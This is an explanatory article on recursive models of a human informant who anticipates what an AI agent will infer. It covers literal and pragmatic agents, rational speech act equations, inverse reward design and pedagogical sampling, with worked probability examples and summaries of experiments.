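# Recursive models of an informant who anticipates what an AI agent will infer

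## Why the informant's expectations change what her statement means

A recursive model of an informant is a model of a person that contains a model of whoever is learning from her. Such models are useful to designers of AI systems because people usually consider what the learner will infer. Someone showing a household robot how to load a dishwasher, for example, may slow down or repeat some of her movements for its benefit. A robot whose software allows for this can learn more from the same demonstration, but it can also make a new kind of mistake by treating something she did without thinking as a deliberate lesson. Philosophers, cognitive scientists, game theorists and roboticists have all written about this kind of reasoning, mostly using different terms.

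The informant is the person whose statements, demonstrations or corrections supply the evidence. The agent is the AI system that draws inferences from that evidence and acts on them. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) broadly defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some of the history of an interaction and returns a prediction about that agent. An informant model is a narrower kind that gives the probability of each thing the informant might say or do, given a possible state of the world or of her wishes.

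The agent puts this model to work through Bayes' rule. Write r for the fact that she knows and the agent does not, and d for what she says or does:

P(r | d) = P(d | r) · P(r) / Σ P(d | r′) · P(r′), with the sum running over every candidate r′.

P(r) is the agent's prior belief, and P(d | r) is the informant model, the only term that describes the informant. Two agents with the same prior who watch the same act will therefore reach different conclusions if they disagree about how she chooses. With only two candidates, the rule is easier to follow in terms of odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities of d under each candidate. An act is evidence for r to the extent that she would have been less likely to do it if r were false, and how likely she would have been to do it depends on what she was trying to achieve.

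### The grass example

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows a person walking to a goal while a robot watches. The robot knows that walking on pavement is allowed and has to learn whether walking on grass is too. Suppose it starts with even odds that grass is allowed.

A literal informant tells the truth, or acts to serve her own goal, without considering what the agent will infer. If grass is allowed, both routes suit her equally and she takes each half the time. If it is not allowed, she always takes the pavement. A literal agent assumes that its informant is literal. When it sees her on the pavement, its belief in "not allowed" rises from ½ to (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2/3. If it sees her on the grass instead, it is certain that grass is allowed.

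A pedagogic informant chooses what to say or do for its effect on the agent's beliefs. In Milli and Dragan's simplest version, she picks each option with probability proportional to how strongly a literal agent would believe the truth after observing it. If grass is allowed, the agent's belief in the truth would be 1 after seeing her walk on it and 1/3 after seeing her take the pavement. Scaled to add up to one, those numbers become 3/4 and 1/4, so she takes the pavement a quarter of the time. If grass is not allowed, walking on it would leave the agent's belief in the truth at 0, so she always takes the pavement.

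A pragmatic agent assumes a pedagogic informant. When it sees her take the pavement, it calculates its belief in "not allowed" as 1 / (1 + ¼) = 4/5. The same walk now gives odds of 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, because someone trying to show that grass is allowed would probably have stepped on it. Ordinary conversation works this way too. *Meaning and Communication*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a professor who announces that some students have passed the exam and so also conveys that not all of them have.

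The answer 4/5 is right only if she was teaching. If she was just walking, the right answer was 2/3, and the pragmatic agent is overconfident. A literal agent is underconfident if she was teaching. Milli and Dragan drew the figure to compare these two mistakes, and they prove that a pragmatic agent with an informant who isn't teaching never does better than a literal agent with one who is.

However careful the informant is, a literal agent can learn only so much from an act that is best under two rival hypotheses. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) derive the limit in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a paper on robots that help with a task while working out its goal. If one hypothesis leaves the informant a single best act and the other leaves her two, an agent with prior belief b in the more restrictive hypothesis can raise that belief only to 2b/(1 + b). Walking on the pavement is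 such an act, and at b = ½ the formula gives the 2/3 found above. At b = 1/10 it gives 0.18, so an informant who knows that the grass is off limits can do little to convince an agent that strongly doubts it, because all she can do is walk on the pavement. A pragmatic agent using the proportional rule reaches only 0.20. To get further, the agent has to assume that the informant more strongly favours the more informative act.

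### Softmax choice

Softmax choice is the usual model of how strongly the informant favours better options. She picks option a with probability proportional to exp(β·V(a)), where V(a) is the option's value to her and β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows she settles on the best option, splitting evenly if several tie, which is why the literal informant in the grass example takes each route half the time. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, trace the rule to work on human choice in psychology and econometrics. They also give a reason specific to teaching, which is that a person cannot see exactly what the agent believes, and some randomness in her modelled choices can stand in for her errors in estimating those beliefs.

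The proportional rule is a softmax with the logarithm of the agent's belief in the truth as the value and β set to 1. Doubling β changes the weights from 1 and 1/3 to 1 and 1/9. The informant then takes the pavement only a tenth of the time when grass is allowed, and a pragmatic agent that sees her on it becomes 10/11 confident that grass is not allowed. As β grows without limit, the rule approaches Milli and Dragan's model, in which a pedagogic informant always walks on the grass if she may. In that limit, seeing her on the pavement makes the agent certain that grass is not allowed, even if it began at 1/10.

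The choice of V matters a good deal. Milli and Dragan mention that modellers more typically use the belief itself as the value, without the logarithm. With β at 1, this produces a sloppy teacher, who takes the pavement about 34% of the time when grass is allowed and only 66% of the time when it is forbidden. A pragmatic agent that assumes such a teacher ends at 0.66, slightly below the literal agent. Knowing that an informant is pedagogic therefore tells an agent very little about how much to conclude. The agent also needs to know what she is optimising and how well she does it.

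### Depth, and four ways of counting it

Depth is the number of models of the agent nested inside the agent's model of the informant. A literal agent has depth 0 because it models an informant who doesn't consider the agent at all. A pragmatic agent has depth 1 because it models an informant who expects a literal agent. To model an informant who expects a pragmatic agent, the agent needs depth 2, and so on. In the grass example, each additional level of depth makes the pavement more informative.

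The same characters have different numbers in different literatures. Rational speech act models, which cognitive scientists use to explain how listeners infer intended meanings from words, have listeners (L) and speakers (S). Milli and Dragan give the same number to a human and the robot that responds to her. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac number all the characters in a single sequence that alternates between human and robot. Interactive POMDPs, planning models in which an agent holds beliefs about the world and about the other party's beliefs, use the same kind of numbering, by strategy level (the number of nested layers).

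| Character | Depth of the agent | Speech act models | Milli and Dragan | Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | Interactive POMDP strategy level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal informant | – | no label | H0 | H0 | 0 |
| Literal agent | 0 | L0 | R0 | R1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic informant | – | S1 | H1 | H2 | 2 |
| Pragmatic agent | 1 | L1 | R1 | R3 | 3 |

The label R1 is easy to misread because it refers to the pragmatic agent in one paper and the literal agent in the other. Milli and Dragan also call their R1 the "pedagogic robot", although the human does the teaching. Each step in depth adds one informant and one agent, so an agent of depth k needs strategy level 2k + 1.

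### Where the regress came from

Philosophers met this problem first, when they tried to define what it is for a person to mean something. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) starts with the idea that a speaker means something if she intends to produce a belief in her audience. This definition is too broad, because a man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at a murder scene intends the detective to form a belief but has not told the detective anything. So the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise her intention.

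Even this is too weak for Grice, who compares showing a husband a photograph of his wife with another man to drawing him the same scene. The photograph convinces the husband whatever he thinks I intend, and would have done so even if I had left it lying about. The drawing convinces him only if he sees that I am trying to tell him something and not just doodling. Grice counts only the drawing as meaning, because he requires the speaker to intend her effect to come about "by means of the recognition of this intention". He noticed that this looks like a reflexive paradox but denied that it is one.

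By that standard, the pedagogic informant in the grass example does not mean anything by her walk. She chooses her route to influence a literal agent, which never considers that she might have chosen it for that purpose. She is like the man with the handkerchief, except that she is not trying to deceive anyone. She takes recognition of her intention into account only at the next level up, where she plans for a pragmatic agent.

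Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, showed that Grice's conditions are still not enough. Suppose a woman wants a man to believe that the roof leaks. While he watches, she arranges evidence of a leak by putting a bucket under a damp patch she has just made. She knows that he is watching, but he doesn't know that she knows. He doesn't take the bucket as evidence, but he reasons that she wants him to believe in the leak, that she wouldn't want this unless there were one, and so that the roof leaks. She foresaw and intended this reasoning, so she meets all of Grice's conditions. Yet she has not told him that the roof leaks, or even tried to. In terms of depth, the man is a pragmatic agent and the woman is a layer ahead of him. To deal with such cases, Strawson required a further intention, that the audience recognise the speaker's intention to have her intention recognised.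 He doubted that even this would be enough.

Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, report that Stephen Schiffer found a way in 1972 to build, in principle, a new counterexample against any finite number of "she knows that he knows" steps. In their own version, the early edition of a newspaper says that *A Day at the Races* is showing tonight, and the late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Ann, who has read the correction, asks Bob whether he has seen the movie showing tonight. If Bob has read only the early edition, he will think of the wrong film. If he has read the correction and Ann knows it, but he doesn't know that she has read it too, he will still think of the wrong film, because he thinks she has read only the early edition. Each added "knows that" condition fixes one case but allows another, more elaborate one.

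Schiffer concluded that speaker and audience need mutual knowledge, meaning that each knows the fact, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that she knows it, and so on without end. Warner (2025), in *Gricean Theories of Reference*, still follows Schiffer in adding this condition, under the name "common knowledge", to the definition of speaker meaning.

### Stopping, or finding a fixed point

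Clark and Marshall noted that an endless list is a problem for anyone who has to check it. If each item takes any time at all, Ann should never finish choosing her words, yet she does so in a few seconds. An AI agent has the same difficulty. Its belief depends on the probabilities in its informant model, and those probabilities depend on what the informant expects the agent to believe, so without a bottom layer the agent has no number to start from. Fisac and colleagues call this a "bottomless recursion".

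A designer can end the regress by putting a literal informant at the bottom, picking a depth, and having the agent compute upwards from there, as in the grass example. Another option is to look for a fixed point, a pair of informant and agent rules that a further round of mutual reasoning leaves unchanged. Clark and Marshall credit Gilbert Harman with a similar idea, which replaces the endless list with one self-referential statement, that A and B know both the fact and this very statement. They object that a shorter statement does not reduce the checking, and for Ann that seems right. This is less of a worry for an agent working with explicit probabilities, since once it has a fixed point, it can confirm it with a single round of calculation. For example, if the informant walks on the grass exactly when it is allowed and the agent reads her that way, applying the proportional rule to this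 pair of rules gives the same pair.

Unfortunately, the opposite code passes the same test. If she walked on the grass only when it was forbidden, and the agent interpreted her accordingly, neither would have a reason to change as long as only the agent's belief mattered. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a red and a blue button used to request a red and a blue object. Pressing blue to request the red object works if both sides expect it. Some earlier results on such games assume that the two parties can coordinate before they begin, but a person who has just met a robot has agreed on nothing with it. An agent that starts its reasoning from the literal informant will not arrive at the opposite code, because she never walks on forbidden grass. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use this literal informant to break ties. They prove that in one class of tasks their pragmatic robot, R3, has already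 reached an optimal equilibrium, so no further levels are needed.

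## Rational speech act models: inferring meaning from the choice of words

Rational speech act models apply the reasoning of the grass example to language. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, write the basic version as three rules, one for each of the characters L0, S1 and L1:

L0(s | u) ∝ T(u, s) · P(s)

S1(u | s) ∝ exp(β · [log L0(s | u) − C(u)])

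L1(s | u) ∝ S1(u | s) · P(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, u is an utterance, and T(u, s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs scaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

The literal listener, L0, rules out every state in which u is false and leaves the others in their prior proportions. Bayes' rule gives the same result for an informant who is equally likely to say u whenever it is true, so L0 is a literal agent. The speaker, S1, makes a softmax choice, as the pedagogic informant did in the grass example. She also subtracts a penalty C(u) for the effort of saying u. The pragmatic listener, L1, applies Bayes' rule with S1 as its informant model.

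If L0 has a flat prior, S1's rule is a product of three factors: T(u, s), N(u)^(−β) and exp(−β·C(u)), where N(u) is the number of states in which u is true. Scontras and colleagues match these, in order, to three of Grice's 1975 maxims for cooperative conversation, which ask a speaker to be truthful, informative and brief. Only the last two factors depend on β. An S1 with a low β may therefore be vague or long-winded, but it never says anything false, because L0 would then assign the true state zero probability.

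### The blue square

Suppose the speaker and the listener both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say a single word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Each object is equally likely to be the one she means, the words take equal effort to say, and β is 1.

On hearing "blue", L0 gives the blue square and the blue circle ½ each. On hearing "circle", it would be certain of the blue circle. So when S1 means the blue circle, "circle" is twice as good as "blue" and she says it twice as often. When she means the blue square, her two true words are equally good. Her choices are:

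| Object she means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

When L1 hears "blue", it compares the entries in that column. Its belief in the blue square is ½ / (½ + ⅓) = 0.6, and a further round of reasoning would raise this only to about 0.64. "Blue" is true of both blue objects, so its literal meaning alone would leave the belief at 0.5. The belief rises because she would probably have said "circle" if she had meant the circle.

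Removing "circle" from the speaker's vocabulary reverses L1's conclusion. "Blue" is then her only word for the blue circle, so she says it every time, while she still says it half the time for the blue square. The probability L1 assigns to the blue square falls to ½ / (½ + 1) = 1/3, although L1 has heard the same word about the same objects.

Making "circle" costly has a milder effect. At a cost of log 2 (about 0.69), "circle" is no better than "blue" for describing the blue circle, and L1 stays at ½. If the speaker is instead more careful, with β at 2 and no costs, she says "blue" for the circle only a fifth of the time, and L1 rises to 0.71.

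### The 2012 experiment

Frank and Goodman (2012) introduced this kind of game in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* and tested the model on people recruited online. Participants saw three objects and placed bets adding up to 100. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a particular object. Another learned that a speaker had used a certain word, such as "blue", and bet on which object she meant. A third group made the same bet knowing only that she had used a word they didn't know. Frank and Goodman used the third group's answers, which measured how much each object stood out, as the prior.

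*Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) reports 206 people in the speaker group, 263 in the listener group and 276 in a third group. Frank and Goodman used seven types of arrangement, which differed in how many objects shared the target's features. They set β to 1 and gave every word the same cost, without fitting either to the data.

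The speakers' average bets correlated with S1's predictions at 0.98. The bets about the unknown word barely correlated with the listeners' bets (0.19), but when Frank and Goodman combined them with S1, the correlation rose to 0.99. This figure slightly overstates how well the model does, because some of its predictions are trivial and require no theory of mind, such as that "blue" does not mean the green square. When Frank and Goodman left out all predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation was 0.87, which is still a good fit for a model with so little room for adjustment. However, these are averages over many people who each made one judgement, so they don't show what any one person was thinking, or to what depth.

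### Which words could she have used?

Frank and Goodman could give everyone the same list of words, but an AI agent reading a typed request has no such list. The blue square example shows that a single word on the list can decide the answer. Suppose L1 isn't sure that the speaker thought of "circle". With β at 1, "blue" favours the blue square only if L1 is more than 75% sure that she did.

Scontras and colleagues describe the choice of alternatives as an open issue. Some modellers take them from linguistic theory, while others use a preliminary experiment to find them. For example, to model remarks like "John is a whale", researchers first asked people which features they associate with each animal. It can also make sense to include silence as an alternative if the speaker might reasonably have said nothing.

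They also suggest weighting each utterance by how easily it comes to mind. β amplifies cost but not this weight. A more rational speaker therefore tries harder to save effort, but she is no more inclined to say the first thing that comes to mind.

*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) uses language models to supply the alternatives. A language model generates candidate sentences or interpretations, further calls to a language model assess them, and explicit rules select among them. One test uses sentences like "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die", which suggests that something about the killing was unusual, since the speaker could have said "killed". The program generates natural descriptions of a typical and an untypical killing, then rejects an interpretation if it finds a simpler way to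 express it than the given sentence. Over 15 such stories, the program chose the expected interpretation about 80% of the time for both plain and roundabout sentences. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the typical killing, whichever sentence it was given.

Human raters found the proposed sentences about as natural as the matching hand-written ones. The assessments were less reliable. In a reference game with four distractors, the program often kept adding detail to descriptions that, according to a human annotator, already singled out the target. Tsvilodub and colleagues ran both tests on a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so a newer model might assess sentences better.

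Listing natural alternatives automatically would remove much of the manual work, but the list would still be a guess about what this particular speaker considered. The three case studies also replace S1 and L1 with other rules, so they don't show how well the speech act equations would work with such lists.

### Different priors and mixed motives

The basic equations use the same P(s) for everyone, but this example gives L0 its own. Suppose a listener hears that someone threw fifteen marbles into a pool and that some of them sank. If the speaker's only alternative was "all", L0 has a flat prior over whether all of them sank, and β is 1, then "some" triples L1's odds that not all of them sank. But because marbles sink, L1 might start with odds of 99 to 1 that they all did, and hearing "some" would only lower those odds to 33 to 1.

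People don't behave like this. In an experiment by Judith Degen and colleagues, which Scontras and colleagues describe, participants still concluded that not all the marbles had sunk. Degen fixes the model by letting the listener question its own prior. The listener then takes a surprising remark as evidence that the world is unusual, perhaps one in which marbles sometimes float.

Many other repairs work in the same way. The modeller adds an unknown x to the speaker's rule and has L1 infer it along with the state:

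L1(s, x | u) ∝ S1(u | s, x) · P(s) · P(x)

If x is the weight above which something counts as heavy, L1 can interpret both "heavy elephant" and "heavy backpack". If x is a comparison class, L1 can infer whether "tall" means tall for a child or tall for a basketball player. Inferring x is also useful when speaker and listener do not share a vocabulary. *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents* (Smith, Goodman and Frank, 2013) connects the problems of learning and using language, since people learning a language can work out what words literally mean by considering why speakers use them.

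The listener may also be unsure how much the speaker knows. If she has seen only crumbs on John's plate and says that he ate some of the pizza, she may have avoided "all" because she couldn't be sure of it. Scontras and colleagues report that Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller found people less inclined to infer "not all" when the speaker had less information.

The speaker may also have mixed motives. Someone who calls a friend's haircut "an interesting look" is trying to be both kind and informative. Erica Yoon and colleagues model this by giving S1 a weight x on informing the listener and 1 − x on leaving him with a pleasant belief. Their model can infer the speaker's motives from her remark if it is given her true opinion, and can infer her opinion if it is given her motives. An agent that knows neither has to rely heavily on its priors about both. If she has a motive that the modeller did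 not include, such as wanting to mislead, the agent will attribute her words to one of the motives in its model.

### Does Grice's scheme need a literal listener?

Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, object to the bottom layer, the literal listener L0. They work in relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's account of how hearers recover what speakers mean. In Grice's scheme, a hearer who notices that a speaker's literal words fall short of the maxims looks for a meaning that would make the speaker cooperative, and the speaker counts on this. S1 doesn't, because she plans for L0, which takes words at face value. Unger and Buschmeier cannot see what useful part a literal listener plays here. They add that the "pragmatic speaker" is really a naive one, suited only to a language that has nothing but literal meaning, like the few words of the reference game.

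In one of their examples of this difficulty, Alan invites Lisa to supper and she declines, saying that she has eaten. Taken literally, this is true of anyone who has ever had a meal, so L0 learns almost nothing from it and S1 has almost no reason to say it. Yet Alan understands at once that she has had supper this evening. Relevance theorists conclude that hearers don't need to work out a separate literal meaning before reaching the intended one.

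A defender should concede the point about the name, since S1 falls short of Grice's standard for meaning something, as the pedagogic informant did in the grass example. But Scontras and colleagues offer the equations as a description of the problem a listener has to solve. They leave open how the mind solves it, and don't present L0 as a stage in anyone's thinking. The bottom layer is literal meaning, which modellers can write down.

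L0 can also infer more than the objection suggests, because it updates all its beliefs. In another of Unger and Buschmeier's examples, Peter offers Mary coffee and she replies that she doesn't want energising drinks so late in the day. If L0 already knows that coffee is an energising drink, it can learn that she doesn't want any just by ruling out the states in which her remark is false. For Lisa's supper, a modeller could treat the period she is talking about as another unknown x, but this works only if the modeller thinks to include the right period among the options.

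Relevance theory has a similar problem. Its hearer tries interpretations in order of how easily they come to mind and stops at the first that is relevant enough. To turn this into a program, Unger and Buschmeier write and order a small set of interpretations by hand. This removes the literal listener, but the modeller must still choose the alternatives, which are now interpretations instead of utterances.

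Their objection is strongest against the claim that the basic model formalises Grice. An AI agent can still use S1 as its informant model if S1 predicts what people say. The 2012 experiment is evidence that it does so in one-word games, and Unger and Buschmeier also allow its use in that setting.

### From beliefs to rewards

S1 cares only about what the listener believes, but someone giving instructions to an AI agent usually cares about what it will do. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces informativeness in the speaker's utility with the reward that the listener will earn. The speaker is a mushroom expert advising a forager. Each mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its features, such as being green or spotted. She can give an instruction to take a particular mushroom or a description of what one feature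 is worth. A literal listener follows an instruction if that mushroom is available, and otherwise picks at random. After a description, it updates its belief about that feature's value and makes a softmax choice among the available mushrooms.

The speaker can see the first patch of mushrooms but not the later ones. If the listener is going to make H choices, the average value to her of an utterance is

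U(u) = (1/H) · U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_future(u)

U_present is the reward the speaker expects from the listener's choice in the patch she can see, and U_future is the average reward she expects over patches the listener might meet later. The horizon, H, is how long the listener will act on her words without further help. In simulations, speakers with short horizons often gave instructions, while those with horizons above 2 used only descriptions.

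Sumers and colleagues compare this speaker to an engineer who designs a reward function to make a machine behave well. Neither the reward function nor the sentence has to express everything the engineer or speaker wants. L1 performs inverse reward design, inferring what the speaker must value to have thought this sentence worth saying. This requires knowing her horizon, or how far ahead she is looking. When the simulated speaker considered only the first patch but L1 assumed that she was looking further ahead, L1 generalised too far and did worse than L0. Sumers and colleagues avoided this by having L1 infer the horizon together with the rewards. An instruction suggests a short horizon, so L1 draws fewer conclusions from it about other patches.

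Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) then tested the model on human speakers in *How to talk so AI will learn*. Ninety-nine participants each advised 28 tourists, who would visit one, two or four patches, producing 2,772 utterances. They mostly gave instructions for a single patch and descriptions for longer trips. From this advice, a literal listener would have earned an average of 0.79 per choice in future patches. A pragmatic listener that knew the horizon would have earned 0.93, and one that inferred it 0.94. Pragmatic listeners that assumed a fixed horizon would have earned 0.83 or 0.91, depending on the horizon, so even a fixed guess was better than a literal reading with real speakers and a mixture of trips. But the participants chose from drop-down menus, so the pragmatic listeners knew every utterance a speaker could have chosen.

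The advice also improved learning by trial and error. Over 25 choices, a learner without advice lost 12.14 points compared with always choosing the best mushroom. Starting from a literal reading of the advice cut this loss to 10.23 points, and starting from a pragmatic reading with an inferred horizon cut it to 9.55.

Participants regularly chose true descriptions where the model's speaker, who cares only about reward, would exaggerate. Suppose that spots are worth 1 point and that one of three mushrooms in a patch is spotted. With the settings that Sumers and colleagues use, a literal listener picks the spotted one about 91% of the time when told the true value, and more than 99% of the time when told "2 points". Sumers and colleagues suggest combining the reward objective with the older aim of conveying true beliefs. An agent that ignores this second aim will treat honest figures as possible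 exaggerations, and learn less from them than it could.

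## Pedagogical sampling: learning from examples chosen by a teacher

An informant can also teach by example. Someone who wants a program to filter her email might pick a few messages and mark each as wanted or unwanted. How much the program should conclude from them depends on how she picked them. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) compares three assumptions a learner can make about how the examples were chosen.

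In weak sampling, the teacher picks an object regardless of the concept and then labels it correctly. If the concept is "cat", she might pick the desk and say that it isn't a cat. Each of the n objects in the room has a 1/n chance of being picked whatever the concept is, so the learner learns only from the label. In strong sampling, she picks at random from the objects that fit the concept. If concept h covers |h| objects, each has a probability of 1/|h|, so an example is more probable under a narrower concept that includes it. In a room with ten animals, two of them cats, she is five times as likely to pick a particular cat if the concept is "cat" as if it is "animal".

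Under pedagogical sampling, the teacher chooses examples based on what she expects the learner to infer from them. To teach "animal", she would show a cat and a goldfish rather than two cats. Weak and strong sampling describe literal informants, and pedagogical sampling describes a pedagogic one.

### The teacher and learner equations

Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman introduced the pedagogical model in 2008. It consists of two rules, one for the teacher and one for the learner:

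P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

Here d is an example or set of examples, h is a concept and P(h) is the learner's prior. The teacher makes a softmax choice, as the speaker S1 does, with α in place of β. At α = 0, the teacher samples at random from the examples that fit the concept. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, which gives the proportional rule from the grass example.

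These two equations refer to each other, so unlike the speech act equations, they have no bottom layer. Shafto and colleagues look for a fixed point by starting from weak or strong sampling and applying the equations in turn. There can be several fixed points, and where they start determines which one they reach. They add that people may arrive at the same answer without explicit recursion.

Their smallest example is a game in which the learner has to find a segment of a line. Suppose the line has three squares and the segment covers one, two or three neighbouring squares, which makes six possibilities. The teacher labels two squares as inside or outside the segment. If the segment is the whole line, a random teacher would label each pair of squares a third of the time. Only labels on the two end squares rule out every shorter segment. After either of the other pairs, a literal learner would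 give the whole line a probability of ½. A teacher who follows the proportional rule therefore labels the two ends half the time and each of the other pairs a quarter of the time. If she labels the first two squares as inside, a learner who expects her to follow this rule gives the whole line a probability of 3/7, compared with the literal learner's ½.

### Tests on people

Shafto and colleagues ran three experiments to test the pedagogical model against weak and strong sampling. In the first, 73 students played a game with rectangles. Eighteen of them saw a rectangle and clicked on two points to help someone else work out where it was. Adjusted for area, 87% of their points inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of their points outside it were close to its edge. Random sampling would have spread the inside points evenly.

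Those 18 then became learners, along with 26 students who had not taught. When they believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points, both groups tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners. The remaining 29 students, who chose their own points to ask about, did not. The learning result is weaker evidence than the teaching result because, as Shafto and colleagues acknowledge, strong sampling also predicts fairly tight rectangles.

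The second experiment distinguishes better between the two models. Twenty-eight students looked at 27 lines of varying length and chose three to teach someone the range of lengths. Strong sampling predicts three medium lines, but nearly half the students chose a short, a medium and a long one, as the pedagogical model predicts. Another 84 people saw three lines and judged which other lengths belonged to the same category. Some saw lines that a teacher had chosen, and others saw random ones. The experimenters told half of each group that the lines came from a teacher and the other half that they were random.

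People who believed that a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths. The range was narrowest among people who saw random lines but believed a teacher had chosen them. A pragmatic agent makes the same mistake when it assumes that someone who is just out walking is trying to teach it something.

In the third experiment, 86 students worked with three features that could switch one another on. In one arrangement, feature 1 switches on both of the others. In another, a chain, feature 1 switches on feature 2, which switches on feature 3. Thirty of the students each chose two features to switch on in front of a learner, and their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97. Switching on feature 1 usually turns everything on in both arrangements, so a literal learner who sees it done twice can't tell which is right. A learner who knows that a teacher did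 it can favor the first arrangement over the chain, because a teacher showing the chain would have used her second turn on feature 2.

The students who had taught first drew all four inferences that the model predicts in such ambiguous or surprising cases. Those who had not taught drew only two, and their lead over the control group in the ambiguous cases was marginal (p = 0.054). The rectangle game produced a similar gap. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples suit which concept, so they don't have to work through the recursion as learners. If so, some people will reason about a teacher much less well than the model predicts, especially on unfamiliar material.

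Whether an example is good also depends on how well the learner can perceive differences. In an earlier study by Avrahami and colleagues, the categories were hard to tell apart near the boundary, and people preferred examples well away from it. The pedagogical model predicts this preference too, if it includes noise in the learner's perception.

### What the teacher leaves out

A learner who trusts a teacher to be thorough can learn from what the teacher leaves out. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that a toy only squeaks or that it squeaks and lights up. An adult demonstrates only the squeak. Under weak sampling, the child still thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. But if the toy also lit up, a teacher who follows the proportional rule for this child would show the squeak alone only a third of the time. A child who expects this becomes 1 / (1 + ⅓) = 75% sure that there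 is no light.

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested this inference on 85 preschoolers in a museum (*The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, 2011). Their toy could squeak, light up, play music and show a reversed reflection of the child's face. In one condition, the experimenter said she would show how the toy worked, made it squeak twice and left the child to play. In another, she did the same but broke off right after the demonstration, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In a third, she pretended to discover the squeak by accident. The remaining children saw no demonstration.

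| What the child saw | Other functions found (out of 3) | Seconds of play | Share of play spent on the squeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full lesson | 0.72 | 119 | 68% |
| Interrupted lesson | 1.30 | 180 | 53% |
| Accidental discovery | 1.20 | 133 | 38% |
| No demonstration | 1.15 | 206 | – |

The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison because these children saw the same demonstration and received the same friendly attention, but had less reason to think that the experimenter had finished.

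A second experiment with 64 children showed that children can also learn from a lesson meant for someone else. Children who overheard the experimenter teaching another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, compared with 0.50 after a direct lesson. Those who overheard her teaching their parent found 1.31, and those who heard her say to herself that she liked the squeak found 1.00. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that a teacher fits her lesson to what her learner already believes, and that a preschooler can assume that another child, but not an adult, knows about as much as she does. The researchers cannot fully rule out that children paid less attention to a lesson for a parent, although these children learned the squeak just as well.

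The children who had the full lesson reasoned sensibly but were wrong, because the experimenter had withheld three functions. An AI agent that assumes its teacher is thorough can make the same mistake. If a person shows it one way to file a document, it may conclude that no other way is acceptable, even though the person only had time to show one.

### Cooperative inference

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, ask how well a teacher and a learner can do if they reason about each other without limit. They set α to 1 and give the teacher a prior of her own, P_T0(d), over the examples she might use:

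P_L(h | d) = P_T(d | h) · P_L0(h) / P_L(d)

P_T(d | h) = P_L(h | d) · P_T0(d) / P_T(h)

P_L0(h) is the learner's prior, and the two denominators make the probabilities add up to one. If both priors are flat, solving the equations takes only repeated division. The starting matrix has a row for each example and a column for each concept, with a 1 wherever the example fits the concept. The learner's rule divides each row by its sum, the teacher's rule divides each column by its sum, and alternating between them is called Sinkhorn scaling.

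The smallest matrix that Yang and colleagues work through also fits the example of the child and the toy. In each cell below, the first number is for "only squeaks" and the second is for "squeaks and lights up".

| Demonstration | Start | Learner divides rows | Teacher divides columns | Learner divides rows again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeak alone | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/3 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| Squeak and light | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 2/3 | 0, 1 |

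With more rounds, the 1/4 in the top right shrinks towards zero, until showing the squeak alone means that the toy only squeaks. The grass example has the same pattern of zeros, with the pavement in place of the squeak, but it begins at 2/3 instead of 1/2 because it starts from strong sampling.

For Sinkhorn scaling of a square matrix, Yang and colleagues require at least one positive diagonal, which is a set of positive entries with exactly one in each row and column. The scaling then converges to a single matrix, shared by teacher and learner, in which every row and column sums to one. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2019), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, extend this to matrices with different numbers of examples and concepts. They prove that the scaling converges as long as no row or column is all zeros, although the teacher and learner then end up with different matrices.

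To measure success, Yang and colleagues define the cooperative index, the average chance that the learner recovers the concept the teacher had in mind:

CI = (1/|H|) · Σ_h Σ_d P_L(h | d) · P_T(d | h)

|H| is the number of concepts, and the probabilities are those at the fixed point. For the toy, the same average is 2/3 after one round and 1 in the limit. Yang and colleagues prove that a square matrix reaches 1 only if it has exactly one positive diagonal. Equivalently, it must be possible to reorder the rows and columns so that all the entries on one side of the main diagonal are zero.

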